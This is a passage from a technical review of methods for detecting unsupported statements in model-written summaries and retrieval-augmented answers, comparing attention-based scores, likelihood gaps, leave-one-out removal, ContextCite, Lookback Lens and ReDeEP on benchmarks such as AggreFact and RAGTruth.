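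For summaries, Onyshchuk and colleagues used AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang, Goyal and colleagues assembled from nine sets of human judgments for *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022). Tang and colleagues grouped the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them, because old models make obvious errors that raise a detector's score. On CNN/DailyMail, the detectors they tested scored about 10 percentage points lower on average on the newest group than on the oldest. Onyshchuk and colleagues used 1,116 summaries from the newest group, whose models are BART, PEGASUS and T5.

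They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported summaries that the detector flags and the share of supported summaries that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 50%. They compare the detector with *MiniCheck* (2024), a verifier with 770 million parameters that was trained on artificial factual errors.

| Balanced accuracy on summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, read from T5-base | 57.2% | 57.6% |
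| Attention, read from Flan-T5-large | 55.6% | 61.4% |
| MiniCheck | 69.9% | 74.3% |

Even these low scores for attention may be too high, because Onyshchuk and colleagues chose the threshold on the same summaries they used for the test. Only about 57 of the 558 CNN/DailyMail summaries were unfaithful. With so few, a random detector whose threshold was chosen this way would average about 54% and would reach 57% roughly one time in ten, so the CNN/DailyMail result could be chance. A classifier trained on attention features from CNN/DailyMail and tested on XSum scored 44.2%, worse than random guessing.

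It is also unclear which way the summaries differ. When Onyshchuk and colleagues introduce the measure, they describe low concentration as the warning sign, which is the opposite of what they found for translation.

They conclude that errors in summaries are harder to detect than strongly detached translations, because the average balanced accuracy on the two collections, 57.4%, is lower than the AUC of 0.629 for those translations. But the two measures use different scales. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.629 would correspond to a best possible balanced accuracy of about 59%, and 0.937 to about 86%. By that conversion, the detector did about as badly on summaries as on strongly detached translations.

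Purpose-built detectors also did poorly on these summaries. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, which used a single threshold for each detector, five scored 61% to 70% on CNN/DailyMail and 56% to 70% on XSum.

### Do summaries fail after attention?

Onyshchuk and colleagues argue that the drop occurs because a summarization model, unlike a hallucinating translation model, often attends to the right passage but makes an error when it later processes that passage. Attention weights cannot reveal such an error. But the researchers did not check where the attention went in the unfaithful summaries.

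Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *From Attribution to Abstention*. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters summarized radiology reports and conversations between doctors and patients. Yan and colleagues used attention to identify the source sentences behind each summary sentence, then compared these with the sentences a separate language model, Claude Opus 4.6, picked as support. The two selections agreed closely, with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) between 88 and 97 out of 100.

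But a model could attend to the right source sentences and still write an unfaithful one. When attention identified exactly the right source sentences, the source fully supported only 58% of one model's sentences and 63% of those from the other, HuatuoGPT. When it did not, the figure was 42% for both. These rates imply that about three quarters of HuatuoGPT's unfaithful sentences came with correctly placed attention. This supports the explanation, although a sentence counted as unfaithful even if only one detail was unsupported, and attention may have correctly located the source for the rest of it.

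The types of error in AggreFact fit this explanation less well. Tang and colleagues found that about 70% of the errors in XSum summaries and about half of those in CNN/DailyMail summaries were extrinsic, meaning that they added information not in the article. If the model takes these additions from its weights, a measure of reliance on the source should detect them, so the explanation holds only if models also attend to the relevant passage while adding to it. That is plausible for the Juncker summary, where the model would naturally attend to the surname in the article while writing "Jean-Claude". Comparing the detector's results for extrinsic and intrinsic errors would help to settle this, and part of AggreFact has the necessary labels.

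A change of model could also explain the drop. The translation test used attention from the model that generated the translations, whereas the summary test used T5's attention on summaries that mostly came from other models, which is only indirect evidence of how those summaries were generated.

Other detectors have worked despite such a change. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal values of seven models as they processed texts written by other models. The texts came from RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers, summaries and descriptions of data. The best AUC for each of the seven models was between 0.814 and 0.837, although the largest had eighteen times as many parameters as the smallest.

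These figures combine three tasks, so they are probably too high for summaries. According to *RAGScope* (2026), simple word overlap reaches an AUC of 0.792 on the combined RAGTruth data but only 0.694 on its summaries. Unsupported text is more common in some tasks than in others, so a detector can score higher on the combined data just by recognizing the task. A stand-in reader is workable for a trained classifier but may still hurt an untrained detector.

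Longer sources may also contribute, because a news article offers many more places to attend to than a sentence does. Averaging may contribute too, because one wrong name barely changes the average over a whole summary. Onyshchuk and colleagues changed the task, the model and the length of the source together, so their results cannot show how much each cause contributed.

### Scores that remove the source

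Before the attention test, researchers had built several scores for summaries that compare a text's probability with and without its source.

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, proposed CoCo. It hides the relevant part of the article and measures how much less probable the important words of the summary become:

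CoCo = average over key words of [ P(word | article, prefix) − P(word | masked article, prefix) ].

CoCo's key words are mainly nouns and verbs, because function words are easy to predict and would dominate the average. The scorer is a separate summarization model, usually BART. Hiding whole sentences worked best on two of three datasets. If CoCo hides only single words, the scorer can infer them from the surrounding text, and if it hides the whole article, almost every word becomes improbable.

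In one example, an article reports that Tiger Woods practiced at Augusta on Monday, and the summary calls him "the American". Hiding the relevant sentences reduced the probability of "Monday" by 0.63 and "Augusta" by 0.41, but "American" by only 0.03. Woods is American, but the article doesn't support the word, so CoCo correctly gives it a low score.

Cao and colleagues applied a similar comparison to single entities. The *prior* probability of an entity is its probability given the rest of the summary, and the *posterior* probability also takes the article into account:

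prior = P(entity | rest of summary)

posterior = P(entity | rest of summary, article)

The classifier compared each entity with the 20 labeled entities that had the most similar probabilities. It also used whether the entity appeared in the article. It correctly judged whether the article supported the entity in 93.1% of cases, compared with 92.9% for only checking whether the entity appeared there. The probabilities helped much more with judging whether the entity was true, raising accuracy from 81.3% to 91.0%.

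This is because true additions had a high posterior probability, just like supported entities. The name "Juncker" in an article makes "Jean-Claude" likely even though the article never gives the first name. A source can thus raise the probability of something it does not support by cueing knowledge in the model's weights. A model trained on CNN/DailyMail gave many of the same entities a very low probability, so much of that knowledge seems to have come from the XSum training summaries. Cao and colleagues left misreadings out of these experiments, so the results do not cover cases like the power station in Swansea.

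Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, combined three comparisons in a score called FFLM, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the scorer:

- the probability of the summary with and without the article
- the probability of the article with and without the summary
- the probability of the summary given the article, compared with its probability when a copy of the summary also precedes the article

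The third comparison assumes that a copy adds little if the article already supports the summary.

The table shows the correlation between these scores and human ratings, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect agreement). QAGS-CNN and SummEval contain summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, and QAGS-XSum contains summaries by BART.

| Score | QAGS-CNN | QAGS-XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of word pairs with the article | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
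| CoCo, hiding sentences | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Prior and posterior probabilities | not tested | 0.27 | not tested |
| FFLM | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| FFLM, first comparison only | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

(For SummEval, Xie and colleagues used only the abstractive summaries, so that column is not a strict comparison.)

No score agreed well with human ratings on XSum. FFLM did best on CNN/DailyMail articles, but its first comparison, a weighted form of the likelihood gap, contributed little. The third comparison alone reached 0.74 on QAGS-CNN and 0.55 on SummEval. It subtracts the summary's log-probability when a copy of the summary comes first. The scorer can repeat that copy, so the subtracted term is probably close to 0 and the result is nearly the ordinary sequence log-probability. FFLM's success may therefore come largely from this simple baseline.

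The weak result for the first comparison is surprising next to CoCo, which still reached 0.55 on QAGS-CNN when it hid the whole article. CoCo counts only key words, uses a scorer trained on summaries, and subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms. The last difference could matter a lot, because with logarithms a few rare names can outweigh everything else in the summary. If the article raises the probability of a rare name from one in a million to 0.9, and that of a common word from 0.3 to 0.9, the gains are 0.9 and 0.6 in probability, but 13.7 and 1.1 in log-probability. This is only a possible explanation, since FFLM as a whole got slightly worse on QAGS-CNN without the logarithm.

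In a small sample, the first two comparisons were also best at finding content from outside the article, as the hypothesis predicts for the first, while the third was better at finding wrong names and relations.

Agreement with human ratings rose on all five datasets when the scorer grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters, but not consistently when it grew from 7 to 13 billion. Jia and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize more biases from their training data. Bouke later applied the plain likelihood gap to single sentences, including sentences from meeting summaries.

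### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, returned to attention, but let a classifier learn which patterns matter. For each attention head, they compare the average weight on a token of the context (the prompt, including the source) with the average weight on a token the model has already generated:

lookback ratio = A(context) / ( A(context) + A(generated) ).

Because A is an average per token, the ratio depends on the length of the context as well as its share of attention. If 1,000 context tokens receive 80% of a head's attention and 50 generated tokens receive 20%, the averages are 0.0008 and 0.004, and the ratio is 0.17. If the context has only 100 tokens and attention is divided the same way, the ratio is 0.67. A threshold set on short documents would therefore not suit long ones.

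Llama-2-7B-chat has 1,024 attention heads, so every output token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a linear classifier on these averages to predict whether the stretch contained a hallucination. They trained it on the model's own summaries of 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and its answers to 2,655 questions about given documents. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages and agreed with human judgments in 97% of a small sample of summaries.

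They then trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the other:

| Training → test | AUC, passages marked in advance | AUC, windows of 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answers → answers | 0.912 | 0.871 |
| Answers → summaries | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Summaries → summaries | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| Summaries → answers | 0.820 | 0.660 |

The classifier transferred well when someone had already divided the text into hallucinated and correct passages. In practice the text comes undivided, so the detector has to examine windows that may mix the two. On these windows, the AUC fell from about 0.86 within a task to 0.66 across tasks. Classifiers that used the model's hidden states (the vectors between its layers) did worse, at 0.56 to 0.59. Much of what such detectors learn is therefore specific to a task.

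The learned weights linked more attention to the context with correct text for some heads, as originally hypothesized, but with hallucination for others. A classifier using only the 100 strongest heads of the first kind reached an AUC of about 0.75 across tasks on the marked passages. The 100 strongest of the second kind did almost as well (0.74), and all heads together reached 0.82 to 0.85. Chuang and colleagues suspect that heads of the second kind keep the output consistent with itself. Simpler measures add up attention to the source over all heads, so these opposite signals partly cancel out.

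Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to improve summaries. The model generated eight candidates for the next eight tokens, and the classifier picked one. On XSum, the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Hidden-state classifiers used the same way left the share at 48% to 49%, so choosing among eight candidates does not explain the gain by itself.

The method can work with a newer model that did not write the text. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), Lookback Lens reached an AUC of 0.838 on the output of open models, using Qwen3-14B to process the text in place of the models that wrote it. Adding other features raised the AUC to 0.866.

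### Clinical summaries in 2026

Yan and colleagues also tested whether attention could detect unfaithful sentences in their clinical summaries without training a classifier. They scored each token by adding up its attention to each source sentence and taking the largest total. They then scored each summary sentence by the mean or maximum of its token scores, whichever worked better for the model.

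| AUC | Qwen3-8B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the main source sentence | 0.586 | 0.767 |
| Similarity to the closest source sentence | 0.697 | 0.764 |

Attention was barely useful for the general-purpose Qwen3, and its AUC was only 0.518 with the mean instead of the maximum. For HuatuoGPT, which has medical training, attention did as well as a separate model that compares sentences by meaning. Yan and colleagues credit the medical training, but the two models also differ in other ways.

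Low concentration was the warning sign here, the opposite of the result for translation. But the two measures differ, because Yan and colleagues' score also falls when the model pays less attention to the source as a whole. The score averaged only about 0.02, so most of the attention must have gone elsewhere. A low score may therefore indicate low reliance on the source, as in the original hypothesis, rather than evenly spread attention.

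Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the share of fully supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%, so more than a quarter of the remaining sentences still had some unsupported content. *AgenticSum* (2026), another system for clinical summaries, combines attention with a check of meaning.

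## Does removing the retrieved passages expose unsupported sentences?

Removing the passages exposes many unsupported sentences, but it is less accurate than a good verifier. The main evidence comes from Bouke, who measured the likelihood gap for single sentences on three benchmarks. The gap worked moderately well on two and poorly on the third, which consists of short answers to factual questions.

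### The removal test

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds passages for a question. The language model then writes an answer that should rest on them.

The removal test leaves the finished answer unchanged. A scorer computes how probable each sentence is with all the passages, with none of them, and with each passage left out in turn. The question stays in the prompt throughout. Comparing the first two results gives the likelihood gap. Comparing the result for all passages with the result without passage k gives the *leave-one-out drop*:

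drop_k(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ_t [ log P(y_t | y_{<t}, all passages) − log P(y_t | y_{<t}, all passages except k) ],

where |y| is the number of tokens in the sentence.

Suppose a search about a coffee machine's warranty returns passages A, B and C. The table shows invented numbers for the mean log-probability of a sentence under each condition.

| Sentence | All | Without A | Without B | Without C | None | Largest drop | Gap |
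|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The warranty lasts three years" (only A says so) | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −2.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| The same sentence (A and B both say so) | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −2.9 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| "It covers accidental damage" (no passage says so) | −1.6 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In the first row, leaving out passage A makes the sentence much less probable. In the second row, both A and B give the warranty period, so removing only one of them has little effect on the sentence's probability. The largest drop is then the same as for the unsupported sentence about accidental damage. The gap still distinguishes the two sentences because it is computed with both copies removed at once.

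Computing the gap takes two scoring runs, and leaving out each of K passages one at a time takes K more. For a long document, this can take far more computation than writing the answer did. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) reduced the computation by a factor of more than 300 in some cases. They reused intermediate results, replaced the large model with a smaller one, and removed whole paragraphs first, then tested only the sentences in the important ones. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the drop from removing a whole paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the drops from removing each of its sentences.

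### From dialogue to single passages

After the early scores for summaries, Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, applied the comparison to conversations about a document. Their score, PMI-Faith, is

log P(reply | document, conversation) − log P(reply | conversation).

Both terms in PMI-Faith include the conversation so far, because a reply such as "Yes, in 1994" means little without the question. On a benchmark of 11,059 replies, PMI-Faith had an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.804 for word overlap, the best of the older measures. Without the conversation, PMI-Faith's AUC fell to 0.861.

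This result probably overstates how well the score finds unsupported claims. Nandwani and colleagues also counted generic replies as unfaithful, and a reply like "I'm not sure" is hardly more probable with a document than without one. PMI-Faith also adds up the token scores instead of averaging them, so a short reply can't score very high.

Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, turned the comparison into a score for whole answers. They use *perplexity*, which for a single word is 1 divided by its probability. If P_E is the average perplexity with an empty context and P_C the average with the passages, their formula simplifies to

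ConSens = (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C).

The ConSens score runs from −1 to 1. In one example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer calls him "a biochemist and computational biologist". ConSens skips function words and words from the question, which leaves "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist". A passage about Baker's work on proteins lowers their average perplexity from about 3,978 to 186, so the score is 0.91. A passage about a footballer named David Baker gives −0.94. The word "biologist" has a perplexity of about 2 or less in every condition, because "computational" already makes it likely.

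ConSens separated answers that ChatGPT wrote with a Wikipedia passage from answers it wrote without one, with an AUC of 0.92. But the passage may well support an answer that ChatGPT wrote from memory, so this result is better evidence that ConSens measures reliance than that it measures support.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tries to identify which parts of a context led to a statement. The method removes a random subset of the sentences, half of them on average, and records how probable the statement still is. After at least 32 runs, it fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight estimates how much it contributed to the statement. The fit favors solutions in which most weights are zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence article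 about Antarctica.

Random removal also handles duplicates somewhat better. If each of two copies is missing half the time, both are missing in a quarter of the runs, so the copies share the credit instead of each getting almost none.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this *contributive* attribution because it identifies what caused a statement, even if the cause was a source sentence that the model misread. *Corroborative* attribution identifies what supports the statement. A detector of unsupported text needs corroborative attribution but measures something closer to contributive attribution.

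### A test on single sentences

Bouke tested how well removal detects individual unsupported sentences. The three benchmarks differ in the kind of text they contain.

| Benchmark | Texts in the sample | Sentences | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 600 summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions | 4,191 | 534 |
| TofuEval | 884 summaries of 50 meetings | 2,415 | 446 |
| RAGBench | 598 short answers from six subject areas | 2,951 | 776 |

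RAGTruth is the only one of the three in which people marked the exact unsupported words. It has about 18,000 responses, according to *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Bouke chose the sample so that half of the responses contained unsupported text, whereas *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a share of 29.6% in the full question-answering part.

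The six scorers had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Bouke divided each context into five chunks and left out one chunk at a time. Bouke used 60% of the source documents for development and 40% for testing, and kept everything based on the same document in the same set so that a trained classifier could not benefit from recognizing a document.

Five verifiers judged the same sentences:

- a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text follows from another
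- AlignScore and MiniCheck, both trained to check statements against a source
- ContextCite, with the largest credit of any part of the context as the measure of support
- a 14-billion-parameter language model as a judge, prompted to say whether the context supports the sentence

Bouke also trained a simple classifier on the gap, several summaries of the leave-one-out results, perplexity and sentence length. The table gives AUC on the test documents, using the 14-billion-parameter scorer and the best variant of each verifier.

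| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck, reading the full context | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Classifier with all features | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Likelihood gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| NLI model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

The gap needs no training, and on RAGTruth it clearly beat perplexity (0.657) with all six scorers. Perplexity ranks sentences in the same order as sequence log-probability, so this is the reverse of *HalOmi*, where log-probability was usually better than source contribution. One possible reason is that a summary or an answer can have many correct wordings. A sentence may then have a low probability just because its wording is unusual, and subtracting its probability without the passages removes part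 of that effect.

The full-context MiniCheck and the judge were much better on the first two benchmarks. The judge was a fairly small model by current standards, so a stronger one would probably widen the lead.

On RAGTruth, the classifier detected sentences that contradict the source about as well as those that add something to it, with AUCs of 0.777 and 0.770. This supports the expectation that the likelihood gap can detect misread facts, which attribution methods may miss.

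### The weak result on short answers

Bouke attributes the low scores on RAGBench mainly to parametric knowledge, which lowers the gap for supported answers.

The question format alone does not cause the problem, because the classifier reached 0.800 on the questions in RAGTruth, compared with 0.775 on summaries and 0.736 on descriptions of data. (With only 37 to 121 unsupported sentences per task, these three scores are too uncertain to rank.)

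Memory probably isn't the full explanation, though. The trained verifiers compare a sentence with its source and do not use the gap, yet they also scored only about 0.65 on RAGBench. All the methods received the same shortened contexts, and 23.4% of the RAGBench cases had lost some text, in the worst case almost 90% of the context. The lost text may have included passages that supported the answer. Most of the sample also came from a single collection of biomedical questions, so the result may not apply to short answers in general.

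### Scoring sentences instead of whole answers

ConSens gives one score to a whole answer. To see what a single score loses, Bouke scored each sentence in two ways, once by its own gap and once by the average gap of its answer.

| AUC for finding unsupported sentences | Own gap | Gap of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.745 | 0.690 |
| TofuEval | 0.700 | 0.668 |
| RAGBench | 0.603 | 0.535 |

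An average over the whole answer cannot distinguish the sentences within it, so some loss is inevitable. Scoring individual sentences also helped to detect whether an answer contained any unsupported text. On RAGTruth, each answer's lowest sentence gap had an AUC of 0.814 for this task, compared with 0.736 for its average gap. On TofuEval, the lowest gap reached 0.697 and the average gap 0.608. The improvement was not statistically significant on RAGBench, or on RAGTruth with the smaller scorers. Averaging also hides partial hallucinations in translation.

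### What the test costs

The removal test can require little computation, but the version that requires the least is not the most accurate. Bouke estimated the computation per sentence from the number of runs, the length of the text and the size of the model.

| Detector | Billion operations per sentence | AUC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap, 1.5-billion-parameter scorer | 429 | 0.717 |
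| MiniCheck, reading the full context | 717 | 0.831 |
| Classifier with all features, 14-billion-parameter scorer | 17,897 | 0.773 |
| Language model as judge | 20,376 | 0.853 |

The small scorer needs about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. The gap reaches its best score, 0.745, only with the larger scorer, which by the same estimate should need roughly 4,000 billion operations per sentence.

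MiniCheck takes less than twice the computation of the least demanding version of the gap and is far more accurate, which weakens the case for using the gap to save computation. The gap's remaining advantage is that it needs no labeled training data or separate verifier. That could matter in a language or specialist field for which nobody has trained a verifier, but the three benchmarks are all in English.

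### Combining the test with verifiers

If a verifier and the removal test make different mistakes, using both should help. Bouke trained classifiers on each verifier's score together with the removal features, and trained control classifiers with perplexity and length in place of those features.

| AUC on RAGTruth | Alone | With removal features | With perplexity and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model, one chunk at a time | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.736 |
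| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.744 |
| AlignScore, one chunk at a time | 0.765 | 0.815 | 0.770 |
| MiniCheck, one chunk at a time | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.792 |
| MiniCheck, full context | 0.831 | 0.832 | 0.823 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.844 | 0.798 |

The removal features improved the weaker verifiers but not the two strongest. Three of the verifiers that improved read only one chunk at a time. With the removal features, the chunk-by-chunk version of MiniCheck did about as well as the version that reads the full context, so the features may mostly compensate for a verifier's inability to combine evidence across chunks. On RAGBench no verifier improved significantly, and on TofuEval the judge's score fell from 0.881 to 0.851.

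These results cover only one way of combining the scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used removal to select evidence for a verifier. They asked Llama-3-8B whether its own answer was correct, and showed it either the whole context or only the parts that ContextCite identified as contributing to the answer. The model's judgments were substantially better with the selected parts on two sets of 1,000 questions. The researchers measured whether the answer was correct, which is not quite the same as whether the context supported it.

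### The passage shown to the reader

Removing all the retrieved passages at once provides most of the detection performance. On RAGTruth, the gap alone reached 0.745, and adding the other five removal features raised this only to 0.763. Leaving out one chunk at a time is mainly useful for showing a reader possible evidence, namely the chunk whose removal causes the largest drop.

Three annotators checked these chunks for 120 supported sentences. They judged that the chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%. In a separate sample of 556 supported sentences, a language model rated 88.1% of the chunks as at least partly supporting the sentence, compared with 16.4% of random chunks from the same context.

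Neither check included unsupported sentences. When the detector misses one, removing some chunk still causes the largest drop, so the reader sees a related passage next to a false statement. A careful reader may notice the mismatch, but the passage could also make the statement look verified.

### Using a scorer that did not write the answer

None of Bouke's scorers wrote the answers, so the gap is only indirect evidence of how the writing model used the passages. But this can help detect missing support. If the writing model states a date it memorized in training and a passage happens to contain the same date, a scorer that can't predict the date without the passage will show a large gap, and the detector will correctly not flag the sentence. However, the detector will wrongly flag a sentence if the writing model took the date from the passage but the scorer can predict it without the passage,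 because the gap will then be small. The ideal scorer would therefore make good use of the passages but have memorized few facts.

In practice, the choice of scorer has made only a small difference:

- On RAGTruth, the gap's AUC ranged from 0.717 to 0.745 across the six scorers.
- For PMI-Faith, eight scorers differed by only 0.02 in F1.
- Liu and colleagues compared leave-one-out results from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those from smaller Llama models reading the same answers. The correlation was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion.

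Of the three results, only the Llama result compares a scorer with the model that wrote the text. It may not extend to scorers from other model families, since related models share much of their training data and therefore much of their knowledge.

The evidence on whether larger scorers work better is mixed. Among the three Qwen models in Bouke's test, larger ones did slightly better. Vankov and colleagues found the opposite when they tested whether ConSens could identify which of three retrieved documents an answer came from. The AUC fell from 0.88 with a 1-billion-parameter scorer to 0.82 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Larger models process text better but also retain more facts from training, and which effect matters more probably depends on how obscure the facts are.

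### Unsupported sentences on the right topic

Vankov and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much a passage's topic alone can make a sentence more probable (*topic priming*). They used 657 questions, each based on two consecutive sentences from a biomedical abstract. Removing only those two sentences lowered the answers' average ConSens score from 0.95 to 0.27.

The drop shows that the score responds to the specific evidence. But a score of 0.27 still means the perplexity is about 1.7 times as high without the rest of the abstract as with it. Scores varied widely, and some answers stayed close to the maximum of 1 after their key evidence was gone. Part of the remaining score may be real support, since an abstract often repeats its main finding. The rest would be topic priming, and a detector would miss unsupported sentences that get a higher score from this priming.

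### Split and duplicated evidence

Leave-one-out scoring works best when one passage supports the whole sentence. If a sentence combines a date from one passage with a name from another, removing either passage affects only a few of its words, and averaging over the sentence makes the drop smaller. If two passages contain the same fact, removing just one of them may cause no drop.

Duplicates are common in long documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that appear more than once in reports, papers and slides, e.g. in a chart and in the text below it. For 19.5% of the questions in one benchmark, a required fact also appeared outside the location that the benchmark lists as evidence. A human check suggested that the true figure is closer to a third. Financial reports had the most copies. Search may make the problem worse by retrieving several copies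 of a fact, since they are all relevant to the same question.

Yuan and colleagues then hid the evidence and asked four models the questions again. When they hid only the listed location, 76% to 94% of the previously correct answers remained correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they hid every known copy. Hiding only the listed location would therefore have wrongly suggested that many of these answers did not depend on the document. Each model had only 25 to 32 previously correct answers, but the difference was large for all four.

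ContextCite split the credit among the copies, as the random removals would suggest. The listed passage received about a third of the credit it would have had without copies, and all copies together received about as much as a single passage normally does.

A possible remedy is to find the copies first and remove them together. In each of three models, doing this automatically closed 78% of the difference between hiding one location and hiding every known copy. The likelihood gap can detect unsupported sentences without this search because it removes the whole context, but it can't show which passage matters.

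### Facts available elsewhere

Removing the whole context does not help when a fact is also available to the scorer elsewhere, such as in the answer itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the context contains the year of birth, it supports both sentences. But the second follows from the first, which stays in the target prefix, so removing the context may hardly affect the second sentence's score.

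The content of a sentence can also come from the model's weights. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents and compared how four attribution methods scored the same passages before and after training. Scores from ContextCite and two leave-one-out methods, including AttriBoT, were generally lower after training. Scores from the fourth method, which uses the model's hidden states, changed much less.

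The ranking of the passages also changed after training. Agreement between the old and new rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of this change may be a side effect, since training on unrelated documents could also shift the rankings.

A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already learned its content in training. Trinh and colleagues tried to use the scores to identify which passages came from the training documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Removing a passage changes the prompt but not the knowledge stored in the weights, so telling these two cases apart may require signals from inside the model.

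## Can a model's internals separate what it read from what it remembered?

A model's internals can, to a considerable extent, separate what it read from what it remembered. In controlled tests, a small classifier can identify from a model's hidden states whether the model read a name in the prompt or recalled it, with more than 90% accuracy. This only partly helps to detect unsupported text, because a model can read the right passage and still misreport it.

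### Why one number is not enough

When a model has retrieved passages to answer from, a low source contribution is ambiguous. The model may have remembered a correct answer, or its memory may have overridden the passages.

Several detectors therefore compute two scores, one for how much the model uses the context and one for how much it uses parametric knowledge. The second score should help with words such as "of", which depend little on either. But it cannot separate a correct memory from a wrong one, since in both cases the model uses the context little and memory heavily. For this reason, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, limit their hypothesis to passages that are relevant, correct and sufficient. They expect a hallucination when the model relies much more on memory than on such passages.

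### How ReDeEP computes the two scores

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, start from a division of labor inside transformers. Attention heads bring in information from the passages, while each feed-forward network works roughly like a lookup table for stored knowledge:

FFN(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) · v_i,

where x is the vector at the current position and the k's and v's are learned vectors. If x resembles the pattern k_i, the network adds v_i. A vector that represents the capital of Germany might match a pattern whose v makes "Berlin" more likely.

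Some attention heads are *copying heads*, which means attending to a token makes that token more likely as output. Researchers can find them from the weights alone by multiplying a head's matrices by the model's input and output matrices. The product shows how attending to each vocabulary token changes every token's logit. In a copying head, most of the product's eigenvalues are positive, so tokens tend to raise their own logits. Sun and colleagues used an approximation of this test that needs less compute.

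The context score for one head and one output token takes three steps:

1. Find the 10% of context tokens to which the head attends most.
2. Average their vectors from the model's last layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the last-layer vector at the output token.

The score is high if the model is writing something close in meaning to what the head attended to.

The memory score uses the *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate vector into next-token probabilities as if it were the final one. Sun and colleagues apply it before and after a feed-forward network and take the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a passage places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. Before the feed-forward network, the logit lens gives "Mars" a probability of 0.8 and "Paris" 0.2. Afterwards it gives them 0.3 and 0.7, so the divergence is about 0.13. The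 score would be the same if the network had made the reverse change, toward the passage's answer. The memory score therefore measures how much the network changed the prediction, not whether a remembered fact caused the change.

The two scores combine into

hallucination score = (1/T) · Σ_t [ α · Σ_l P_t(l) − β · Σ_(l,h) E_t(l,h) ],

where T is the number of output tokens, P_t(l) is the memory score of layer l, and E_t(l,h) is the context score of head h in layer l. The sums cover only selected layers and heads, and α and β are weights.

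A second version finds the context chunk that each chunk of the answer attended to most, then compares the two texts with a separate embedding model. Attention only selects the passage, and the comparison works like a simple verifier.

### Do the scores track hallucination?

In RAGTruth answers generated by Llama-2-7B-chat, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score in supported answers than in hallucinated ones. Feed-forward networks in the later layers had higher memory scores in the hallucinated answers. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, with a correlation of 0.41.

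Sun and colleagues then disrupted these components by replacing the attention patterns of 32 copying heads with random ones and multiplying the output of five feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes affected the probability of supported answers more than the same changes to neighboring components did. The components therefore matter for producing supported answers, but the experiment does not show that they cause hallucinations in ordinary use.

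They also looked at supported answers that the model could give without any passages. Memory scores were lower for these answers than for hallucinations, although one might expect a model that knows the answer to rely more on memory. This may be because a feed-forward network has little to change when the passage and memory agree. If so, the score measures conflict more than the use of memory, and correct answers from memory would raise fewer false alarms. Comparing these answers with correct answers that the model did not already know would help test this.

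The table gives the AUC of the token version on RAGTruth with one score and with both.

| Model | Context score | Memory score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.723 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.804 | 0.721 | 0.818 |
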